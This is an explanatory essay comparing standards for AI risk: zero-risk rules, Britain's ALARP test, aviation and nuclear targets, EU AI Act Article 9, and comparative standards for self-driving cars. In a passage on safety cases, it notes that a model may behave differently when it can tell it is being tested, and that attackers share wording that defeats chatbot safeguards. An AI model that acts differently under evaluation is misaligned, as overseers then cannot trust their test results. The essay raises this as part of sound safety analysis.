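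If defenders of zero risk advise the hospital to choose the option closest to zero, they are applying a different standard, one that requires the risk estimates they didn't trust in the first place. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle the choice when one design is better in one way and worse in another. For example, one medical chatbot might miss fewer strokes, while another sends fewer healthy people to hospital unnecessarily. Someone must decide how many unnecessary trips are as bad as a missed stroke before we can say which chatbot is closer to zero risk.

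A hospital that follows a zero-risk rule to the letter does get an instruction, to use nothing, but it can be a bad one. Suppose nurses working without the tool make mistakes that cause 4 serious harms a year. By refusing the tool, the hospital fails to prevent three or four of those harms, and anyone who checks only the tool's risk will overlook them. The existing risk on the roads is very large. Traffic killed 36,640 people in the US in 2025, according to *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transport research group TRIP.

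The strength of this objection depends on the system. It assumes that the new system would replace something more dangerous, which requires evidence. If governments refuse to let anyone build an AI that outperforms humans at everything, people keep their present diseases and accidents, but they also keep their present degree of control. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the size of the risks on each side, so pointing to existing risks can't settle it in advance.

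### The Delaney Clause

For almost four decades, US law applied a zero-risk rule to pesticides in processed food. The rule came from the Delaney Clause of 1958, which says that no food additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause makes no exception for small amounts or for additives that have benefits.

In *Les v. Reilly*, Judge Mary Schroeder (1992) recounted how Congress came to adopt the Delaney clause, which bans food additives that cause cancer. The Food and Drug Administration had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman Delaney wanted the door to such exceptions "slammed shut and locked". Scientists testified that they had no way to determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, and that Congress should therefore prohibit all carcinogens in food. Some people now make the same argument for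 zero risk in AI.

Regulators enforced the Delaney Clause literally for 30 years. But Congress had let them permit a carcinogenic pesticide on raw food up to a set limit, and the residue could carry over into processed food as long as its concentration stayed within that limit. If processing raised the concentration above the limit, as drying grapes into raisins can, the clause applied and no residue was allowed.

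In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences study of this "Delaney paradox" suggested that how concentrated a pesticide becomes in processing may have little to do with its cancer risk. The law could therefore ban one pesticide and permit another that caused more cancer.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to soften the rule in 1988. It had found that four pesticides caused cancer, but it kept permitting them in processed food because the risk was negligible. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the EPA generally used "negligible" for an added lifetime risk of at most one in a million. Opponents took the agency to court, and in 1992 Schroeder and two other judges ruled against it, finding the language "clear and mandatory". They knew that experts thought the law unwise, but said that any change was "for Congress to direct".

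The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1993. EPA officials told the Los Angeles Times that at least 32 pesticides were then at risk of a ban (*Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*). William Reilly, a former head of the agency, had warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones. In August 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause, as *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross, 1997) describes. The test for those residues is now a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, but the clause still applies to other additives.

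Regulators applied this absolute rule for decades, and the judges found it easy to read, which counts against the claim that nobody can apply such a rule. Regulators could apply it because laboratory tests can show whether a substance gives animals cancer, whereas no test can show whether food is free of all risk. The history does support the complaint about ranking. The clause covered one hazard and ignored the dose, so regulators could follow it perfectly and still leave people eating the more dangerous pesticide.

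### The benzene decision

The US Supreme Court considered what "safe" means in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, so it set limits as low as industry could feasibly go. In 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1 without estimating how many workers the old limit would harm. Industry witnesses estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, but OSHA dismissed this.

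In 1980 the Court threw out the new limit by five votes to four. Stevens (1980), writing for a plurality of four justices in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, said that "safe" is "not the equivalent of 'risk-free'". Driving a car and breathing city air are risky, Stevens argued, but few people would call them unsafe. A workplace is unsafe only if the risk is significant. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer clearly isn't significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well think that risk was significant. The agency would have to judge risks that fall between those examples.

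Stevens also showed that OSHA had accepted some risk from benzene while maintaining that no level of risk was acceptable. If only zero was safe, OSHA should have gone as close to zero as it could. Instead it started from 1 ppm, partly so that employers wouldn't have to remove benzene at levels little higher than those in ordinary air. It required no regular monitoring or medical examinations below 0.5 ppm, and it left petrol stations, with more than 795,000 workers, out of the standard.

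Later events give less support to critics of zero risk. With more data and analysis, OSHA brought back the 1 ppm limit in its *Benzene* (1987). *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in The Synergist, a magazine for workplace health specialists, reports that OSHA predicted 10 deaths for every 1,000 workers even at this limit. That is ten times the risk in Stevens's petrol example, but OSHA did not set a lower limit because it judged that industry could not feasibly meet one.

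The delay also led to deaths. Researchers at Mount Sinai School of Medicine estimated in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide, but even 30 deaths is a serious harm to accept while waiting for better numbers.

The delay came less from the meaning of "safe" than from the burden of proof. The plurality required OSHA to show that the risk was more likely than not significant. Stevens noted that Congress had put the burden on industry in some other laws on toxic substances. A legislature could do the same for AI. It could reject zero risk as the standard and still require developers to show, before release, that the risk is low. Regulators would then not have to wait for deaths to provide the evidence.

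*The Synergist* also describes a worry called "risk creep". If one death is acceptable, people may come to accept two, three, or a hundred. A written limit gives some protection, because anyone who wants to raise it has to do so openly. OSHA's presumption offered less protection, since nobody had to defend the risk that remained.

### Chatbots without a specification

A demand for no harm at all also leaves failure undefined. David Manheim made a related point about language models in the 2023 essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. Engineers check a product against a specification of what it must and must not do. For example, a manufacturer may rate a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range. If the rod bends too far under those conditions, it has failed. The same rod may pass for one use and fail for another.

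Manheim found nothing comparable for language models. Nobody had specified what the models must not do or where people could use them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, could find known kinds of failure, but there was no agreed standard for judging the results. Manheim argued that if a developer can't say what would make a model unsafe, calling it safe means nothing.

One commenter objected that if the standard for the rod disappeared, the rod would be exactly as strong as before. Another observed that people can discuss when a grizzly bear is safe even though nobody has written a standard for grizzly bears. These objections succeed against Manheim's stronger claim, that a model released without a specification and a test against it is unsafe for that reason. Such a model may be harmless, but nobody knows whether it is.

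In reply, Manheim suggested a narrower version: if people can't describe specific ways a system might be unsafe, they can't claim that it is safe in those ways. This seems right, and it is reason enough to criticize a company that advertises a "safe" chatbot without saying what dangers it means.

A chatbot can hurt people by giving the wrong dose of a drug, by encouraging a delusion or by helping a swindler write to pensioners. A tester who has only the instruction "no harm" doesn't know which of these harms to look for, or which others. Suppose the developer instead requires the chatbot to send any user who describes stroke symptoms to emergency care. The tester runs 30,000 realistic conversations and finds no failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If 200,000 people a year describe such symptoms to the chatbot, up to 20 of them could still get the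 wrong advice.

A buyer can compare that figure with a rival chatbot's, and a regulator can decide whether 20 is too many. The developer can also say that it has not tested the chatbot on drug doses and warn against using it for that purpose, just as a rod's maker states the load the rod will bear.

Some developers have published long descriptions of how their models should behave, and outsiders can test the models against them. But no description will cover everything users might ask. A developer can honestly claim only that a general chatbot rarely fails in certain named ways and may fail in others.

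### Which absolute standards survive

People who treat zero as a goal, as Sweden does with Vision Zero, can accept all of this. The goal can still direct effort, but engineers need risk estimates to decide which junction to rebuild first.

A ban on a named act, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, can also guide action, because a government can enforce it without showing that any system is free of risk. But as the Delaney Clause shows, people who apply such a rule can't take account of how small a risk is. A ban therefore suits cases where even a small risk is too much, or where people lose little by giving up the banned act. Lawmakers have to judge risk to identify those cases, but they can do so once, in advance, instead of leaving the judgement to each developer.

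The argument also doesn't refute guaranteed safe AI, whose proponents claim only that a system meets its specification if their model of the world is right. The rule of three doesn't apply to that claim, because a proof covers every case in the model rather than just a sample, as a test does.

An absolute standard fails when it requires a useful AI system to carry no risk of any harm before anyone may use it. Developers can't build such a system, and no test could confirm that they had. People who adopt this standard but still want the benefits of AI end up choosing a level of risk anyway, as OSHA did with its 1 ppm limit for benzene, and never have to explain why they chose that level.

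## Reducing risk until it is tolerable

On the risk-management view, anyone who deploys an AI system should have to say how much risk they accept and why. A standard can then be strict without guaranteeing zero harm, if it includes a rule for judging the remaining risk. Britain has one of the best-developed rules of this kind, which requires employers to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

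### The coal mine case behind ALARP

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Edwards, a miner, died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. His widow sued the Board, which argued that it couldn't afford to shore up every roadway in every mine. The law required only what was "reasonably practicable", and the Court of Appeal had to decide what that meant.

Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" meant less than everything physically possible. The mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board had not shown that, and the widow won. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) still treats the case as the authoritative English explanation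 of ALARP.

The test is deliberately weighted towards safety. Under *Edwards*, a company must take a precaution that costs £1.10 for every £1 of harm it prevents, because £1.10 isn't grossly more than £1. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would allow the company to skip it. The owner must also weigh the cost against the risk before the accident, and prove afterwards that the precaution wasn't reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put the same burden of proof on employers in nearly all British workplaces.

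The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces that Act, added numerical limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) it sorted risks into three regions according to a person's chance of dying from them in a year:

- **Unacceptable:** above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the activity must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits.
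- **Tolerable:** between those limits and about 1 in a million. People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that it is ALARP.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below about 1 in a million. Inspectors don't usually press for more, though employers must still take precautions that are reasonably practicable.

HSE offers these figures as guidelines, and the upper limit for workers is high. In recent years, about 1 in 250,000 British workers has died in a workplace accident each year, so a job at the limit would be about 250 times as dangerous as the average job. Most of the protection therefore comes from the middle region, where an employer well under the limit still has to justify every precaution it leaves out.

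### A calculation for driverless forklifts

Suppose an AI system steers ten forklift trucks around a warehouse where 40 people work. The operator estimates that each worker has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by a truck, which falls in the middle region. An engineer proposes laser scanners that bypass the AI and stop a truck whenever someone is too close. They would prevent 80% of the deaths and cost £100,000 over a ten-year life.

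Expected deaths over ten years, without scanners: 40 × 1/20,000 × 10 = 0.02

Deaths prevented: 0.02 × 80% = 0.016

To compare this with the cost, the operator needs a monetary value for preventing a death. The Department for Transport values preventing a road death at roughly £2.5 million at recent prices, and other British regulators have drawn on its figure. It is based largely on surveys of what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, so it isn't the price of a particular person's life.

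Value of the deaths prevented: 0.016 × £2.5 million = £40,000

The scanners cost 2.5 times the value of their benefit, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator probably has to buy them. HSE has never set the ratio above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate. Its guidance does mention factors from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which were up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, from 2 when the risk is low to 10 when it is high.

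The engineer also wants to rebuild the warehouse with separate walkways, at a cost of £800,000. With the scanners fitted, only 0.004 expected deaths remain. Eliminating this risk would be worth £10,000, so the cost is 80 times the benefit and the operator may refuse.

The calculation leaves out injuries, which would strengthen the case for both measures. It also depends heavily on the estimate of 1 in 20,000. If the true risk is 1 in 2,000, the scanners prevent £400,000 of harm, four times their cost, and the walkways cost 8 times their benefit instead of 80 times. If the trucks are thirty times as dangerous as the operator thinks, the risk is above 1 in 1,000 and the operator must reduce it whatever the cost.

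### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Under European and American guidance for large aeroplanes, each kind of catastrophic system failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A catastrophic failure is typically one that would destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board. The guidance also states that no single fault may cause such a failure.

The figure came from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk among them:

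1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets pairs of numerical safety targets in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. New plants should at least meet the Basic Safety Level. Once a plant reaches the much stricter Basic Safety Objective, inspectors generally stop asking for improvements, though the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

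| Risk | Upper limit | Level at which regulators generally stop pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a person outside a nuclear site from an accident there (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Nuclear accident that kills 100 or more people (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
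| One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | No separate level |

Some rows give one person's chance of dying, while others give the frequency of an event that could kill hundreds. A developer that borrowed "one in a billion" for a chatbot would have to say whether it meant per conversation, per user or per year.

These industries show that a society can state what risk of disaster it will tolerate and still run a very safe service. But setting a number would not have made anyone safer by itself. The industries also had long accident records and parts, such as valves and relays, whose failure rates engineers could measure.

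### How far Article 9 makes providers go

The EU's AI Act applies a version of this approach to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety components of medical devices. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to reduce risk until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The EU institutions disagreed about how far providers should have to reduce it.

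The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The wording closely followed EU law on medical devices, which defines the phrase as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that the Commission omitted this definition. Its proposal therefore seemed to leave no room for providers to consider what a precaution would cost, or even how it would affect the system's usefulness.

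The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to limit the duty to the risks "most likely to occur" and to those that providers could reasonably reduce. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed broader changes based on reasonableness. The adopted text, shown as of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, combines parts of all three.

| | Commission (2021) | Parliament (2023) | Adopted text (2024) |
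|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible", involving experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
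| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The final text kept Parliament's "technically feasible" but dropped its references to outside stakeholders and the weighing of benefits, as well as the word "reasonably" before "judged". The Council's idea remains in paragraph 3, which limits the whole article to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a grave risk that nobody can reasonably reduce from Article 9, when such a risk ought to be a reason not to release the system. A court would probably resist this reading.

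The adopted article doesn't mention cost. Another month of testing is nearly always technically feasible, so a strict reading would require providers to reduce risk almost "as far as possible". A looser reading relies on the word "reasonably" and on the requirement that measures be "appropriate and targeted". Lawyers disagree about which reading is right. The article also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but doesn't supply the thresholds, and the draft standard prEN 18228 also leaves the acceptable level to the provider.

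No court is likely to settle this soon, because Article 9 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the article without changing its text. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and the longer delay was mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

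The duty does not apply to systems already on the market by the new dates until someone significantly changes their design, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The driverless forklifts would fall under different rules. The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 9 and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

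### Whether cost should count

Before the final negotiations, Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote in support of Parliament's approach. Their best evidence comes from medical devices, where manufacturers already had to reduce risks "as far as possible". An international standard had treated the phrase much like ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and a revised version of the standard required manufacturers to reduce every risk without "room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

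Companies still considered cost under the rule, but it gave them a reason to hide their calculations, and the regulator couldn't challenge any it didn't see.

In practice, medical device makers now demonstrate that they have reduced risk "as far as possible" by showing that their methods are state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI, and worried that "state of the art" would mean whatever large technology companies currently do. In January 2023, Google was reportedly ready to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. Under such a standard, competition between a few companies could loosen everyone's safety duties.

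Fraser and Bello y Villarino would take the rule from negligence law instead. Courts consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many deaths, but it would make cars nearly useless. Similarly, lowering the power of a surgical device that cuts with electricity makes it safer, but if the power is too low, the device can't cut.

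Reasonableness can also count against releasing a system, because a provider may have done everything technically feasible and still have a product whose risks are too high for its small benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a compromise because the test of gross disproportion favours caution and some regulators demand a greater disproportion as the risk grows.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), argues that the adopted Act already works this way. Its banned uses correspond to HSE's unacceptable region, its high-risk uses to the tolerable region, and most other uses to the broadly acceptable region. For high-risk uses, Teichmann says, providers must reduce risk until reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits.

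This is a sensible way to apply the law, but the Act doesn't contain the test. Article 9 never mentions gross disproportion, and "technically feasible" is on its face stricter than "reasonably practicable". The comparison of regions is also loose, because HSE sorts activities by how large the risk is, whereas the Act sorts AI systems mostly by what they are for. A recruitment tool can be high-risk whether it treats one applicant in ten unfairly or one in ten thousand.

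Opponents of reasonableness fear that companies will use cost to excuse harm. The best-known example is an analysis that Ford sent to the US road safety regulator in 1973 about fuel leaks when cars roll over. Ford estimated that adding an $11 part to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burnt vehicles. It valued those losses at $49.5 million, using the regulator's figure of $200,000 per death, and concluded that the change wasn't worth making.

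Many people find such a calculation repellent, even when it is done carefully. But ALARP with a factor of 3 would have required Ford to fit the part, because the cost was only about 2.8 times the benefit. The case is an argument against weighing cost and benefit equally, and against letting the company that pays for the precaution do the weighing alone.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept much of this worry. They note that commercial providers have an interest in settling every uncertainty in whatever way lowers their costs, and that "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators won't tolerate recklessness. The Commission once brought a court case over a similar worry, arguing that "so far as is reasonably practicable" excused British employers from duties under an EU directive. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not proved its claim.

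On balance, the argument for counting cost openly is stronger, since companies count it anyway. But British employers have to defend their calculations to inspectors and, if prosecuted, carry the burden of proof in court, whereas most providers under the AI Act will assess their own compliance. The Commission's proposal included a sentence requiring providers to tell users about the residual risks, but the adopted Article 9 replaces it with a reference to the Act's general rules on information. If Europe adopts the reasoning of ALARP without the outside scrutiny, the opponents' fear will be justified.

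### When nobody knows the probability

Applying ALARP requires an estimate of the risk, and nobody has a credible one for many AI failures. The forklift operator can at least count near misses, but a chatbot's developer can't predict how soon somebody will find wording that defeats its safeguards, because attackers search for such wording and share it. One model may also serve thousands of businesses, so the same flaw can harm people in all of them on the same day.

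AI developers can't simply copy aviation's approach to software safety. Testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one machine, to show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by the rule of three. Aviation authorities therefore require stricter development and checking of software when an error would have worse consequences, rather than asking for a failure probability. For example, engineers must trace the most critical code back to written requirements, and nobody can do that for the millions or billions of learned numbers in a neural network.

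HSE often avoids the arithmetic too. In most workplaces, its inspectors judge ALARP by whether the employer follows recognised good practice, such as fitting a standard guard to a standard machine. This works in trades that have learned from many accidents. Good practice for AI is new and changes quickly, and as the Google episode shows, companies can change it for commercial reasons.

Even so, a decision doesn't always need a precise estimate. If the forklift operator thinks the yearly risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, it should fit the scanners even if the risk is at the low end. Only the decision about the walkways might depend on where in that range the risk falls. Such cases are probably common where a precaution is cheap, and people who say that ALARP is useless without exact probabilities overlook them.

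For the harder cases, engineers write a safety case, in which they state a claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Britain has required one from offshore oil and gas operators since the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

For the forklifts, the main claim might be that the trucks are acceptably safe in this warehouse at up to 8 km/h. It would depend on three smaller claims: that the scanners detect a person in time, that the brakes work when the AI has failed, and that staff can't switch the scanners off to save time. Engineers could support the first two with measured failure rates and the third with an inspection. The argument's main strength is that it relies on well-understood parts, such as the scanners and brakes, and hardly at all on how the AI behaves, which nobody understands well.

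That approach is much less useful for a chatbot or a recruitment tool, because the harm is in the AI's answer and no simple device can recognise a bad one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes other arguments. Developers of advanced AI could argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. The last is the hardest to test, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

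A safety case should also state how confident its writers are, as Habli asks. The effect of a little doubt is larger than most people expect. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a safety system fails at most once in every 10,000 times that someone needs it. The assessor has said nothing about the remaining 1%, where in the worst case the system always fails. If x is the doubt and y the claimed failure rate, the chance of failure is at most:

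x + (1 − x)y

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001, this comes to about 0.0101, or 1 in 99. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and other software reliability researchers published this kind of bound in 2011 and showed how demanding it is. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need to be about 99.9% confident in the claim of 1 in 10,000.

The worst case is deliberately pessimistic, since a system that had always failed would have attracted attention. But it shows that "1 in 10,000" means little without knowing how confident the assessor is in that figure. For AI, that confidence is usually an expert's opinion, and nobody has a long record of AI safety cases to check whether assessors who said 99% were right 99% of the time.

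Safety cases can also go wrong because their writers expect to find that the system is safe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a careful one would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the deaths. The people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe.

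An AI developer that writes its safety case after announcing the release date is under even more pressure to conclude that the system is safe. Independent reviewers with access to the system and the power to delay its release would help, but they can't supply a probability that nobody knows. When there is great doubt and the potential harm is severe, a provider that takes ALARP seriously has to restrict the use, add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI, or wait.

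### Rights as risks

Article 9 also covers fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, as Guide 51 does, so providers have to describe threats to rights in the same terms as physical injuries. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the acceptance of residual risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

Suppose a recruitment tool screens 10,000 applicants and rejects 30 of them because of their ethnic background. The probability of this harm is 0.3%, but its severity is harder to state because the unequal treatment is itself a wrong, in addition to the lost wages. Each of the 30 has as strong a claim as if the tool had rejected 3,000 people for the same reason, and the employer can't justify the rejections by saying that it treated the others fairly or saved money on recruitment.

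Defenders of risk management can reply that judges also weigh rights against other interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if they are provided for by law, necessary and proportionate. A judge applying the Charter considers whether the limit had a legitimate aim, whether there was a less intrusive way to achieve it and whether the core of the right was preserved. But showing that the total expected harm is small doesn't settle any of these questions, and some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, can't be weighed against other interests at all.

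Teichmann acknowledges that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for bias or loss of privacy, and wants providers to use the Charter and the case law to judge what is reasonable. That is better than letting each provider invent a threshold, but few engineers can read case law well enough to make that judgment. *The European Union's AI Act*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, warns that the Act "may deliver far less than it promises" in protecting fundamental rights.

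Early evidence supports the warning. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in high-risk AI. Providers generally knew about the risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many overlooked other rights. Providers of tools that assess children's reading, for example, often failed to consider the right to education. Many providers relied on human oversight, although the person overseeing a system may trust it too much or miss its mistakes. FRA also found that many people in the field don't know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights.

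Measurement is still necessary, because without it nobody would discover that the recruitment tool rejected those 30 people, each of whom saw only a single rejection. The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) offer a useful model. Under them, a company that can't deal with every harm at once must start with the most severe, judged by how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right, but must still deal with the rest. A provider that followed the Principles would use its error rates to find and rank problems. It could not accept a difference in how its tool treats men and women as residual risk unless it could justify that difference under discrimination law.

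## Judging an AI system against what it replaces

An employer who applies ALARP weighs the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent. That calculation leaves out how dangerous the job was before the employer introduced the AI, which many people see as the obvious place to start. On this comparative view, the hospital should switch on its improved triage tool because patients would suffer 0.6 serious harms a year with it and 4 without it.

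Judging an AI system against what it replaces is attractive because nobody has to agree on what a life is worth or how many deaths are tolerable. People already live with the old risk, so it seems hard to object to a system that lowers it. But they may live with that risk only because they had no alternative. The comparison also needs a decent measurement of both risks.

### At least as good overall

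French railway engineers turned this comparison into a formal criterion called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to carry no more risk overall than an existing system that does the same job. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB, alongside ALARP, as one way to decide which risks are acceptable.

"As a whole" lets the designer accept more risk from one hazard in exchange for less from another. Imagine an old metro line on which 6 people per 100 million journeys die by falling onto the track and 1 dies in a collision. A driverless replacement has doors along the platform edge, which cut deaths from falls to 1, but its trains run closer together, which raises deaths from collisions to 2. The total drops from 7 to 3, so the new line passes.

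Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set a slightly stricter test than GAMAB in its 2017 report. It held that the state may license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a "positive balance of risks". Vehicles exactly as safe as human drivers would satisfy GAMAB but not this test. The commission added that if the balance is positive, some technically unavoidable risk is no reason to keep the vehicles off the road.

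The comparison can also favour deploying AI systems sooner. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled 500 possible futures for self-driving cars in the US. They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, waiting did not save lives in any of these futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

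That result depends on the cars improving faster after deployment, and on the public not turning against them while they do. The second assumption looks doubtful. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business. The choice RAND studied is now largely historical, since Waymo's cars appear to have passed the 75% mark for serious crashes.

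### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the countries adopted identical requirements in two votes because two treaties govern the subject. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and Britain, and a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also covers the US, China and Canada, which never joined the first.

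The rules require a driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes these two tests as a single central principle.

A car could crash less often than a careful driver and still have a flaw that its maker could fix with a cheap software change. Leaving the flaw in place would be unreasonable, so the car would fail the first test even though it passed the comparison with a human driver. Under the first test, a manufacturer therefore has to keep fixing such flaws even after its cars are safer than human drivers.

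Neither test sets a numerical threshold. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft set no quantitative performance requirements, although its provision that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" sounds absolute. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would also let manufacturers define the careful driver using a model of a reference driver, a list of good behaviours or a mixture of the two, provided they explain their method.

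UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the rules' entry into force at "roughly one month" after the vote, whereas a UN official quoted by The Straits Times expected January 2027. The official was right about Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect six months later, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members (at least 13 of the 62) object.

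The June vote was enough to establish Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The "one month" may refer to this regulation, which lawyers at Bennett Jones expected to take effect about a month after formal notice (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). That date doesn't bind manufacturers, because each country then begins its own process for adopting all or part of the text (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). Sidley thinks the US "almost certainly will not" copy it into American law.

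### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain is writing its own standard to go with the UN rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to aim for self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer than they would otherwise be. In June 2026 the government published draft principles for authorising these vehicles and consulted on them until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

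The consultation document, the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), goes back to three candidates from the Law Commissions, the bodies that reviewed the law:

1. to match a competent and careful human driver;
2. to match someone who never has an accident through their own fault;
3. to be safer, overall, than the average human driver.

The second is close to an absolute standard for crashes that the machine itself causes. The third is a positive risk balance. Everyone who answered the Law Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When the government proposed the first option in 2022, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one or that meeting it would reduce collisions.

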